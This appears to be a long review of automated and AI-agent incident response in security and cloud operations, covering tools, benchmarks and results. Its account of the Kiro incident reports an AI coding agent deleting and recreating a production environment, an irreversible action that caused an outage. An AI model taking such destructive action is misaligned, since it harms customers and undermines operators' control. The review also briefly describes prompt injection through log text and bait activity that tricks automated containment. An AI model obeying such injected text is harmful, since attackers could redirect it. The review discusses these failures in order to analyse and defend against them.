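Freitas and Gharib, both of Microsoft, report that TITAN increased Defender's incident disruption rate by 21% and made disruption 1.9 times faster, at 99% precision. They do not give the rate before TITAN, so it is unclear how many more incidents Defender disrupted.

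#### Acting earlier, and acting on bait

Microsoft has since extended attack disruption to accounts that an attacker may use next, which it calls predictive shielding. It forecasts where an attack will spread and restricts accounts there, including those of senior administrators. Precision is harder to define for such actions because, if nobody attacks a restricted account afterwards, the restriction may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

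An attacker could also turn automatic containment against the company it protects. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) describes a technique for producing activity suspicious enough to make the defense disable legitimate access. High precision in ordinary use gives little protection, because the detector would be correct that an attack was under way. According to longform.social, Enriquez also describes an incident in which containment spread across a company and staff raised an emergency before realizing that Defender was the cause. The site is a weak source for the details, but the confusion is plausible because a wave of blocked accounts looks much the same whether an attacker or the company's own defense caused it.

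### Recommendations learned from analysts

Microsoft's guided response uses trained models to recommend actions and leaves the decision to an analyst. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas et al., 2024) describes its design. Most of the original Copilot for Security features used language models, but guided response uses random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

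The software trains two kinds of model each week on analysts' past work. A triage model predicts whether an analyst would grade an incident as a real attack, a false alarm, or a "benign positive", meaning harmless activity worth knowing about. An action model predicts which of three responses an analyst would choose for an alert: contain the user, isolate the machine, or stop the virtual machine. Hand-written rules then identify which user or machine the recommendation applies to. The models also take the organization's identity as an input, so they can learn, for example, that one security operations center isolates machines more readily than another.

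Every 15 minutes, the software applies the current models to new incidents. It also lists up to five similar incidents from the same organization in the previous 180 days. Analysts see a recommendation only if it meets a precision threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, the triage model covers 41% of incidents and the action model covers 62% of alerts.

In an offline test by Freitas and Gharib, the triage model graded 220 of the 1,149 real attacks (19%) as something else, and an analyst who trusted every grade would have dismissed them. Freitas and Gharib report this error as 2.4% because they divide by all 9,160 incidents in the test, including those that were not real attacks.

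The action model did much better, with an average score of 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The test used only alerts on which analysts had taken one of the three actions, so it measured whether the model could predict the right action once somebody had decided to act. It did not measure whether the model could tell when to act, and most alerts in practice receive no action. Analysts chose to contain the user in 67% of the test cases on average, so a model that always recommended this would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

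Customers gave positive feedback on 89% of the recommendations they confirmed or dismissed. This suggests that analysts find the recommendations useful, but their agreement doesn't prove the recommendations were correct. A model trained to predict analysts' choices will also reproduce any mistakes they make consistently.

Guided response operates at L1. Freitas and Gharib argue that a fully automated system would need confidence of around 99% to avoid disabling critical equipment, a requirement that often makes full automation impractical. Microsoft says attack disruption meets that standard, but it acts only on attacks its detectors recognize with high confidence. Both products rely on learned judgments and short lists of containment actions. They differ mainly in how much confidence they require and whether Microsoft lets them act alone.

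### Defenders trained in the CAGE challenges

A model trained to imitate analysts is unlikely to find a better response than theirs. Reinforcement learning could find one, but an untrained defender cannot practice on a company's network during real intrusions, so researchers train defenders in simulators. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

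The best-known simulated tests are the CAGE challenges, public competitions that use a simulator called CybORG. "Red" agents attack a network, and competitors submit "blue" agents to defend it. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three challenges, two set in a small company network and one in a network of drones.

Trained defenders did well from the start. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reproduces the organizers' baseline results. An agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, clearly beat a fixed rule, an agent that acted at random and one that did nothing. The fixed rule was a weak comparison because it could only restore machines. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a winning entry that lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the harder of two active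 attackers. A defender loses 10 points for each step in which the operational server is compromised, so the entry kept that server safe almost all the time.

The winner of the first challenge had trained against the same two active attackers it faced in the final test, an advantage that a real defender would lack. Its developers trained one policy against each attacker and a third to choose between those two policies. The only other attacker in the test did nothing.

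#### What a CAGE 4 score measures

The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, uses a larger network with five blue agents, each seeing only its own part of the network. Simulated employees try to work, and occasionally one falls for a phishing email and lets the attacker in. At each of 500 steps, a blue agent can monitor or analyze its machines, set up a decoy, remove malicious processes, restore a machine to a clean state, or block or allow traffic between zones. Restoring a machine takes it out of use for a while.

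The blue agents share one reward. They lose points when employees cannot work or reach a service and when the attacker damages a system, so a score closer to zero is better. The simulator also deducts a point for every Restore command, a penalty that the reward tables in the challenge's instructions omit.

Two trained defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the standard points of comparison. KEEP represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert uses one policy to choose among several specialized ones. Rice and colleagues ran both against the challenge's standard attacker and a more destructive one they wrote. Both attackers choose their moves using tables of probabilities. After taking full control of a machine in a part of the network it has not finished exploring, the standard attacker uses half its moves to explore further, while the destructive one uses 5% to explore and nearly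 all the rest to do damage.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Destructive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Losses rose about sixfold. Part of this increase would occur with any defender, because the new attacker does more damage with each machine it controls. Still, a defender's score against the standard attacker is a poor predictor of its losses against a different one.

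Even the 51-point gap between the defenders under the standard attacker is hard to interpret. About 40 points of it come from the penalty for Restore commands, which the simulator applies even when it discards the command because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. Both defenders have a check that keeps them from sending such commands. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell by 146 points, making it about twice as bad, although the simulator carried out exactly the same actions at every step and the network was no less safe.

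Chance also affects the scores. The test fixes the random events in the network but not the random choices in the defender's policy, and two runs of the same policy differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. Retraining adds much more variation. Rice and colleagues corrected two faults in KEEP's training program and trained KEEP from scratch three times. Its average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

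They also wrote a simple rule that supervised KEEP and could order extra restorations. By KEEP's criterion, 65.2% of the rule's restorations were justified, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's. When the rule sent commands to busy agents, the score was 333 points worse than KEEP's alone, almost entirely because of the penalty. When the rule waited until agents were free, there was no clear difference in score. These results undermine any claim that CAGE 4 scores have shown trained policies to be better than hand-written rules, but they do not establish that the rules are as good.

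#### A language-model team

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, used language models to control blue agents in the CAGE 4 simulator. They converted its data into text, and at each step the model returned an action and a reason for it. If the software could not parse the answer, the agent did nothing for that step. The prompts had to define every action. Without a definition, a model treated "Remove" as a command to disconnect a machine, but the action erases malicious processes.

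A team of KEEP agents scored better than a team of five GPT-4o-mini agents and ran about 104 times faster, taking 45 seconds per experiment instead of 78 minutes. Speed may matter less outside the simulator, since 78 minutes is only a second or two per decision, far quicker than an analyst. In teams with one language model and four KEEP agents, o3-mini earned the highest reward of the models tested but was also the slowest.

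The comparison gave KEEP an advantage. Castro and colleagues trained the KEEP agents to maximize the CAGE 4 reward, but told the language models only that they were experts defending a network, without mentioning a reward. Each prompt contained just the agent's last action and current observations, so the model could not follow an intrusion from step to step. Each test ran for two episodes, far too few given the variation that Rice and colleagues found across 100 episodes. Most of the language models were small, chosen to save time, and all were available by early 2025. The result is therefore weak evidence about what current models could do with a memory of the incident and tools to investigate it.

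## Language-model agents that investigate and repair

The language models that Castro and colleagues tested as network defenders received only their last action and their current readings. Agents for cloud operations usually have more information, because they keep a record of the incident so far and can query logs, measurements and deployment histories before they act. An agent chooses each step during the incident, after reading the last result, whereas a runbook sets out in advance which step follows which result.

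### From an alert to a rollback

Consider again the payment release that keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. With some invented readings, an agent's work might go like this:

1. An alert reports that checkouts take four seconds instead of one. The agent lists possible causes: a surge of customers, a slow database or a fault in the payment service.
2. It queries traces, which record how long each request spends in each service. The database answers quickly, and the payment service accounts for most of the delay.
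3. Calls to the payment service have doubled, which fits a surge of customers. But the number of orders hasn't changed, and the extra calls turn out to be retries from the checkout service. The agent rejects the surge as an explanation.
4. It looks up recent deployments and finds that a new payment release went out 40 minutes earlier. Memory use has climbed on the servers with the new release and stayed flat on two servers that still run the old one.
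5. It proposes a rollback to the old release. If its permissions include rollbacks, it carries this out. Otherwise, it asks an engineer.
6. It checks whether checkouts are fast again, memory use is steady and the backlog of payments has cleared. A message that the rollback command succeeded would not prove any of this.
7. If the service has recovered, the agent stops. If it hasn't, or if the evidence cannot separate the remaining causes, the agent passes the case and its findings to an engineer.

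At step 3, an autoscaler would have wrongly added copies of the payment service, each with the same leak, because it can't distinguish retries from new customer requests. An engineer could write a playbook for this incident, but would first have to anticipate the whole chain of events from the cache to the retries. If the database had been slow, the agent would have acted differently from step 2 onward.

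The formula that Zhao and colleagues give for this loop has a second part, which limits what the agent may do:

dₜ ∼ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P), and if dₜ is an action aₜ, then aₜ ∈ Aₜ(allowed)

In the first part, the agent bases its next decision on its evidence, knowledge, tools and permissions. The second part limits its actions to a set that it may carry out without a new human decision. In the example, step 3 removes the surge from the candidate causes (B) and adds the order count to the observations (O), but nothing the agent learns can add an action to the allowed set. An agent that is certain the release is at fault still can't roll it back if it may only restart servers. But the limit doesn't make the agent's choice correct. If the set includes rollbacks, the agent can roll back a healthy release after a mistaken diagnosis.

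The limit holds only if software outside the model enforces it. Zhao and colleagues recommend a broker, a program between the agent and the cloud platform that checks every request against the permissions and removes secrets. They also advise against giving the model access to passwords or unrestricted command lines.

### A recorded investigation

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's work on a fault in a test application. A configuration error had left the inventory service with no running copies behind its network address, so the shopping cart's calls to it failed. The agent used GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier OpenAI model, and could write database queries over recorded logs, measurements and traces.

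The agent first listed the available tables. It then counted failed calls by service, which pointed to the cart, and searched the logs for errors, finding 1,291 lines that recorded refused connections from the cart to the inventory service. Next it checked the inventory service's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. After examining that service's own logs and its position in the application, the agent named inventory as the cause. The investigation took 31 queries, including one with a mistake that the agent corrected without help.

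The fault was hard to diagnose because the inventory service had stopped receiving calls but reported no errors. NSigma, a statistical method that looks for readings well above normal, ranked the service's request count second to last among 373 readings because the count had fallen. The agent found the cause by tracing the cart's errors to the inventory service.

### Nissist

Most agents in research can only investigate. Of the 22 agents that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two, Nissist and STRATUS, can change a system without a new human decision.

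Microsoft's engineers write troubleshooting guides, which are runbooks for people. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that turns these guides into steps it can carry out. A language model rewrites each guide in a standard form and divides it into nodes. Each node holds a purpose, an action and a link from the action's possible results to the purpose of the next step. The model also extracts nodes from engineers' notes on past incidents, which may be more current than the guides.

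In one example, an engineer reports that service A has lost its connection to service B. Nissist finds the node whose purpose best matches the report, fills in the service names and runs the node's query. The result shows that network readings have been mostly zero for 30 minutes. According to the node's link, this means the problem is genuine and the next step is to check whether other clusters are affected. Nissist looks for a node with that purpose and continues, sometimes into a guide that another team wrote. If its execution engine has no function for an action, an engineer has to do it by hand.

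Nissist can therefore adapt by following a sequence of steps that no single guide contains, although almost every step comes from something an engineer wrote.

An and colleagues tested Nissist with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Every engineer handled all five, some with Nissist and some by hand.

| Result with Nissist | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without human intervention | 77.19% | 52.63% |
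| Steps that needed a person | 11.28% | 15.79% |
| Average number of turns | 2.56 | 5.74 |
| Reduction in time compared with manual work | 98.93% | 94.85% |

A 98.93% reduction would turn an hour's work into about 39 seconds. Some of the time saved must come from not searching through badly organized guides, which a better index might also achieve. The success rates are also hard to interpret, because the design implies ten attempts with Nissist for each incident, and no whole number of successes among 10, 20, 30 or 40 attempts gives 77.19%. An and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the figure.

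Five incidents are too few to predict how well Nissist would work across a large cloud. The study also did not examine what happens when an automated step makes things worse, and in its detailed example Nissist only runs queries. Zhao and colleagues place Nissist at L4 because it carries out supported actions by itself, but the test is much better evidence that it speeds up troubleshooting than that it changes production systems safely.

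### STRATUS

STRATUS, which Chen, Pan and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses the risk that a repair makes things worse. Zhao and colleagues describe a team of agents in which some can only read data and a separate repair agent can make and undo changes.

STRATUS's central guarantee, called Transactional Non-Regression, is that an attempted repair should leave the service no worse than it was before. STRATUS treats each attempt as a transaction, a group of changes that is either kept as a whole or reversed, and undoes the attempt if it makes the service worse. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, compares this property to a rollback mechanism.

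The guarantee depends on three conditions. The examples of failure in the table are hypothetical.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writer exclusivity | Only one writer changes the system at a time | An autoscaler changes the number of replicas, and the undo restores an outdated number |
| Faithful undo | Reversing a change restores the earlier state | The agent deletes data that has no backup |
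| Bounded risk | An attempt can do only limited harm before the undo | A single restart disconnects every customer |

None of these is easy to ensure in a large cloud, where autoscalers, schedulers and engineers all make changes at once. A harmful change can be impossible to reverse. In AWS's October 2025 outage, deleting an active DNS plan also kept the software from applying another.

Even if all three conditions hold, STRATUS could undo every attempted repair and leave the original fault in place, and customers may still lose service between a bad change and its reversal. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS in interactive benchmarks, where researchers inject faults into applications in a test environment. These tests don't measure how often the conditions would hold in production.

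AIOpsLab is an environment of this kind, with 86 tasks that range from detecting a fault to repairing it. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a system that divides permissions among its agents. An Observer plans the work but does not interact with the application, a Probe can run only read commands, and an Executor can make changes only with commands on an approved list. A fourth agent condenses the results for the Observer.

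AOI solved 57 of the 86 tasks (66.3%) in at least one of five runs, while the previous best system had solved 41.9%. Counting the best of five is generous because a failed first attempt at a real repair can do damage, and single attempts succeeded less often. After training, a small model with 14 billion parameters averaged 42.9% on 63 tasks it had not trained on, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 41.3%.

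Yang and colleagues say STRATUS is less safe because it ties reasoning too closely to execution. But STRATUS also keeps its read-only agents apart from its repair agent, so the two designs may differ less than this criticism suggests.

### How well agents diagnose faults

There are more tests of diagnosis than of repair, and scores have risen quickly. OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, gives an agent more than 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and traces from 335 failures. The best agent in the original test solved 38 of them (11.34%).

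| Published | Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenRCA, 335 failures | The required answer about the cause | 11.34% |
| June 2026 | OpenRCA 2.0, 500 cases | The correct service | 76.0% |
| June 2026 | OpenRCA 2.0, 500 cases | A verified path from cause to symptom | 61.5% |
| June 2026 | OpenRCA 2.0, 500 cases | The complete set of root causes | 20.7% |
| October 2026 | 90 cases from eight datasets | The correct component as the first answer | 87.0% |

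The last row comes from Bi and colleagues, who ran six models from 2026 on the same cases. They used three harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with data and carry out its actions. In the simplest, the model receives a package of evidence and answers in one call. In the second, the model writes database queries, as in the inventory investigation. The third is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which lets the model write and run analysis programs.

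| Model | One call | Database queries | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | Not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | Not run | 86.7% |

(MiMo left between 4 and 21 of the 90 cases unfinished, and these counted as failures.)

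A random guess would have been right 5.5% of the time, and the best statistical method, NSigma, was right 38.9% of the time. Five published agents whose investigations were partly prescribed averaged between 16% and 53% on the mid-tier models. Good diagnosis has also become cheap. The most accurate run, at 88.9%, cost about 26 cents and took 277 seconds per case. In another run, GPT-6.1 Sol with database queries scored 85.6% and took 45 seconds per case.

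The rise from 11.34% to 87.0% overstates the progress because the tests differ. Only 14 of the 90 cases came from the original OpenRCA. Before choosing their sample, Bi and colleagues cut 542 candidates to 348 by removing cases with contradictory labels, several faults at once or no visible evidence of the fault. Real incidents can involve several faults or leave no visible evidence. The agents were also given the period of the fault and a list of possible components, and they only had to name the right component. OpenRCA tasks can also require the type of fault and the time it began.

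Reports on the original benchmark are less encouraging. *DataTrace* (November 2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of OpenRCA's cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a full run of five models, which identified twelve types of failure. The most common types persisted in the more capable models, and better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

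Zhao and colleagues report that agents have also had low resolution rates on ITBench, which tests them on live systems. Bi and colleagues included five ITBench cases in their sample. These belong to a group of 17 cases that had the widest range of data but were no easier as a result. The three harnesses averaged between 52% and 71% on this group with the mid-tier models.

Repair also requires more precision than a diagnosis score may reflect. With the mid-tier models, Codex found the right service in 81.4% of service faults, but the right server in only 63.6% of server faults. An agent that blames a service for a failing server could restart healthy programs and leave the server in use.

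Some agents also learn from the incidents they handle. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) presents OpsHarness, which gives a general-purpose agent a layer that learns from labeled past incidents. OpsHarness learned from the earliest 80% of the incidents in each dataset and was tested on the latest 20%. An agent like this can adapt in both senses, by composing a new investigation and by changing with experience.

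### Triage and investigation in a SOC

In a SOC, the loop starts with a security alert. For example, if an employee's account signs in from an unfamiliar country, an agent could check whether the employee's phone is also there, whether the account has created new email rules, and whether other accounts have signed in from the same IP address. It could then close the alert, continue the investigation or send the case to an analyst.

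This work is attractive to automate because junior analysts spend much of their time on alerts that turn out to be harmless, and Habibzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that labor accounts for 80% of a security operations center's budget.

Checking an agent's result is harder in security than in cloud operations. A misdiagnosed website usually stays slow, so somebody investigates again, but if an agent closes an alert about a real intrusion, everything may look normal until the attacker does visible damage.

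In the earlier example of a detector that flags 99 malicious events and 1,000 harmless ones a day, an agent that closed 90% of the harmless alerts would save analysts 900 investigations. If it also dismissed 19% of the real attacks, the share that Microsoft's triage model misclassified in its offline test, about 19 intrusions a day would go uninvestigated. That model is a random forest, not a language model, so the figure only illustrates the size of the problem. The agent would still score very well in a trial that counted only closed alerts or hours saved.

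*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) examines how Microsoft Copilot affects the average time live SOCs take to resolve an incident. Copilot summarizes incidents, suggests responses, explains malicious scripts and turns plain-language questions into log queries. Analysts still decide what to do, so it works at L1 in this role. Live operations are more realistic than a simulator, but resolution time has a serious weakness as a measure, because an analyst who trusts a mistaken summary may close the incident sooner.

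In a convincing trial of a SOC agent, researchers would randomly assign comparable alerts to analysts working with or without the agent. They would also plant known attacks among the alerts and count how many each group missed.

### Failures that fixed rules do not share

A fixed rule can act on a bad reading, but a language model can also invent a convincing explanation of an incident that the evidence doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues report that agents gave invented causes in up to 40% of cases on ORCA-bench, a set of 1,079 on-call tasks on a live test system.

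A correct answer may also lack support. In OpenRCA 2.0, agents named the correct service more often than they gave a verified path, and the gap suggests that about one in five correct answers lacked a sound account of how the fault spread. *DataTrace* describes a similar problem with coding agents. In one study, 0.5% to 23.2% of successful attempts, depending on the model, reached a working fix through a chaotic or unverified process. A lucky diagnosis can still lead to the wrong repair. For example, an agent that correctly blames the payment service but doesn't know about the new release may keep restarting the service.

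Human review is only a partial remedy because people may accept a fluent explanation without checking it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents link every claim to a source record, so that reviewers can see which claims lack one. They also warn that an agent with long-term memory may store a mistaken diagnosis and later retrieve it as evidence for another.

Agents can also behave differently on repeated runs, whereas the kubelet applies the same ranking whenever it has the same readings and settings. Bi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the same 90 cases three times with Codex, and it scored 62%, 69% and 76%. Depending on the harness, Luna answered 30–36% of the cases correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, this share fell to 7–8% in the two harnesses that let the model investigate. Even so, an engineer who tests an agent once on an old incident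 can't be sure it would do the same next time, and a replay after a harmful action may not reproduce the mistake.

The other new failure involves instructions hidden in data. Logs often contain text from outside the organization, such as a name that someone typed into a web form. A conventional program that counts error messages treats this text as data, but a language model processes it the same way as its own instructions, so an attacker could insert text to redirect the agent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep commands separate from the content an agent is meant to examine.

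An attacker can mislead fixed rules too, as the YoYo attack does with autoscalers, but an autoscaler can only change the number of replicas. An agent with many tools might be induced to use any of them. Treating logs as untrusted and filtering what the agent receives can reduce the risk, but allowing the agent only a few actions limits the damage even when the filter fails. This is one advantage of a design like AOI's, in which the agent that reads the logs cannot make changes.

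### The Kiro incident

A disruption at AWS in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate an agent's choice from the permissions people gave it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A system customers use to examine their AWS costs was down for 13 hours.

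The Financial Times also reported another incident in the same few months, involving a different Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the December disruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Amazon said the other incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

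Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* adds that employees said Amazon's AI tools often had permissions similar to those of human operators. In both incidents, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

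The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon has an interest in defending Kiro because it sells the product. AWS's postmortem was internal, so outsiders can't check either account against it.

The accounts differ mainly on blame. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, and that tighter permissions could have prevented it. But a conventional script deletes an environment only if someone has written that command into it. If the Financial Times' sources are correct, Kiro itself chose deletion from the actions its permissions allowed. Wide permissions are therefore riskier with an agent than with a script, even when both run under the same engineer's account.

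AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production and introduced staff training.

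## Systems that mix rules and learned decisions

Many operational systems, like Kiro, combine a model's choices with rules that people wrote, so whether a decision counts as learned depends on which part determined the outcome. The four main combinations are a workflow that calls a model for one judgment, an agent that calls fixed workflows as tools, a written procedure that limits an agent's search, and a model that writes a rule, which then runs unchanged.

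### A workflow that calls a model

Elastic, which sells search and security software, describes a workflow for responding to a ransomware attack in its post *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response*. Scheduled software links 15 alerts into one suspected attack, which starts the workflow. The workflow checks every machine, account and file involved against databases of known threats, then passes the results to a language-model agent. The agent compares the attack with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, finds related logs and writes a summary. The workflow then opens a case for an analyst, with the summary, a severity score and recommended next steps. Elastic claims the workflow cuts average triage time from 30 minutes to under two, but describes no test that produced the figure.

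In this design, the workflow opens a case whatever the agent concludes, and an analyst decides how to handle it, so the learned agent has only an advisory role.

That changes if an engineer adds a step that isolates a machine when the agent's severity score is above 8 out of 10. The isolation then becomes a learned decision, just as a quarantine is when it depends on a malware classifier's score. The engineer also has to write a default for when the model returns nothing usable, like the phishing playbook's rule that sends failed lookups to an analyst.

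### An agent that calls workflows

Elastic also describes the reverse arrangement, in which an agent starts a fixed workflow. An analyst asks the agent to isolate the machine involved in the ransomware alert. The agent identifies the machine as host123 from the investigation and announces that it is about to start the "Isolate Host" workflow. The workflow then runs the isolation command and logs it.

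The company presents the workflow as a safety measure, since a language model might otherwise invent a faulty command. The workflow removes that risk, but the agent still supplies the machine's name. If the agent confuses host123 with host132, the workflow will run correctly but isolate the wrong machine. Engineers can limit the damage by having the workflow refuse certain targets, such as the server that checks everyone's passwords.

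In this example, the analyst decided that a machine should be isolated, and the agent decided which one. It is unclear from the post whether the analyst must approve the plan or only sees it. If approval is required, the agent would be at L3 on Zhao and colleagues' scale. If the agent only announces the plan, it is closer to L4, because nobody has authorized isolating that particular machine.

An agent can also combine fixed workflows in an order no engineer wrote down. With ten workflows and one to three calls, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible sequences, not counting the different names the agent could fill in. Such an agent can be adaptive even though every tool it uses follows fixed rules.

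### A procedure that limits an agent's search

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-of-Action*, gave a diagnosis agent a library of standard operating procedures, short written instructions for investigating particular kinds of fault. They compared this agent with one that used ReAct, a common design in which a language model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. A ReAct agent chooses freely among its tools, and one poor choice can misdirect the rest of the investigation.

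Flow-of-Action guides the investigation through a loop:

1. Software compares a description of the fault with the names of the stored procedures and retrieves the closest matches. If none is close enough, a language model writes a new procedure, using existing ones as examples.
2. The model turns the procedure into program code, so that all its steps run together.
3. The software runs the code and collects the readings. If the code fails, the model rewrites it.
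4. The software looks up past incidents with similar readings, and a helper agent suggests what kind of fault they indicate.
5. The main agent either names the cause or returns to step 1 for a more specific procedure. For example, it might start with network faults in general and then check for a network that has split in two.

At each point, the main agent chooses from a short list of actions, five by default. Another agent proposes most of them, but a fixed rule makes sure the next step of the loop is on the list. Pei and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they lengthened the list. They think a short list leaves the model unable to handle complicated cases, while a long one brings back the random choices.

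The test used 90 faults of nine kinds, which the researchers injected into Online Boutique, one of the demonstration stores from the COLA experiments. An agent could name up to three causes for each fault. The score for location was

location accuracy = (correct locations − 0.1 × incorrect locations) ÷ total locations

and the score for the type of fault worked in the same way.

| Language model | Design | Location | Fault type | Average |
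|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ReAct | 13.11% | 25.22% | 19.17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Flow-of-Action | 54.22% | 53.89% | 54.06% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | ReAct | 47.67% | 23.33% | 35.50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Flow-of-Action | 70.89% | 57.12% | 64.01% |

Pei and colleagues describe their main result as a rise in localization accuracy from 35% to 64%, but these figures are averages of the two scores. Accuracy on location alone rose from 47.67% to 70.89%. The weaker model with procedures also did better on both measures than the stronger model without them.

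Removing the procedures from the GPT-3.5 version lowered its average from 54.06% to 15.39%. Keeping the procedures but removing the instructions for using them in order lowered it to 27.50%. Removing any one of three helper agents also lowered the average by about 20 points, so the procedures do not account for the whole gain.

Newer models may not benefit in the same way. In the October 2026 test by Bi and colleagues, agents whose investigations were partly prescribed did worse than agents that could query the data freely. The two studies used different faults and scoring, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One possible explanation for both is that procedures compensate for weak planning but hinder models that can plan well.

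In Flow-of-Action, the main agent decides the diagnosis. It receives the procedures only as text in its prompt and can disregard them. It can also keep investigating after a helper agent reports finding the cause. The procedures therefore limit the agent much less than a permission check by software outside the model would. The model can also write the procedure meant to guide it. In one example, its procedure for data read and write faults was imprecise but pointed in the right general direction.

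### A model that writes the rule

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a system in which Gemini language models write and improve computer programs. The models propose changes to a program, and automatic evaluators run and score each new version. A database stores the versions, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which ones to show the models for the next attempt. The method needs a score that software can calculate, so it suits problems where the quality of an answer is easy to measure.

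One such problem was how Borg ranks machines for a new job. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor time is still free, and that processor time is then stranded because no job can use it. AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function that Borg was already using and tested new versions in a simulator, which replayed past snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity. The result was a short formula:

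score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processor time the job requests divided by the processor time free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg favors the machine with the highest score, although it also takes other objectives into account. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula gives higher scores to machines on which the job would use equal shares of the free processor time and memory.

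Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The job goes to machine A because its score is higher. On machine B, the job would have left 18 cores free but only 2 gigabytes of memory.

Google tested the formula on recent workloads not used in the search, then installed it across all its data centers. By May 2025, the formula had been in production for more than a year, and Google DeepMind reported that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. On the 96,400 machines that Tirmazi and colleagues studied, 0.7% would equal about 675 machines. The figure is Google's own, but measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results.

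Google's engineers also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have scored the machines. They chose the formula because it performed better and because people can read it, debug it and predict its behavior. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad version would waste capacity but would not put a job on a machine without room for it.

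When Borg places a job, it calculates a score from four numbers, using a formula that an engineer could apply by hand. No language model runs at this stage. The model's part ended when Google adopted the formula, which Borg would use to score every later job until someone replaced it.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported similar work elsewhere in Google's infrastructure. AlphaEvolve refined the rules by which Spanner, a Google database, reorganizes stored data, which reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. It also found better rules for what to discard from a cache in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The post gives no new figure for Borg. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made it generally available in July 2026, so other companies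 can now have a model write their operational rules in the same way.

### Agents that edit runbooks

A model can also propose changes to rules as incidents occur. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) tested this on a live data-reporting service at AWS. The study covered 232 tickets over 17 weeks, with eight engineers taking turns on call.

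In the first phase, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 read each new ticket, searched the runbooks and logs, and posted a diagnosis with recommended steps. Its first comment usually appeared within about half a minute and cost around a cent. The second phase added a second agent, which reviewed each ticket after an engineer had resolved it. It compared the first agent's advice with what had fixed the problem, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit. An engineer could then turn the suggestion into a change request for a colleague to review.

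| Measure | Phase 1 (8 weeks) | Phase 2 (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook change requests | 28 | 21 |
| Change requests per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Average time to resolve an automatic alert | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Average time to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |

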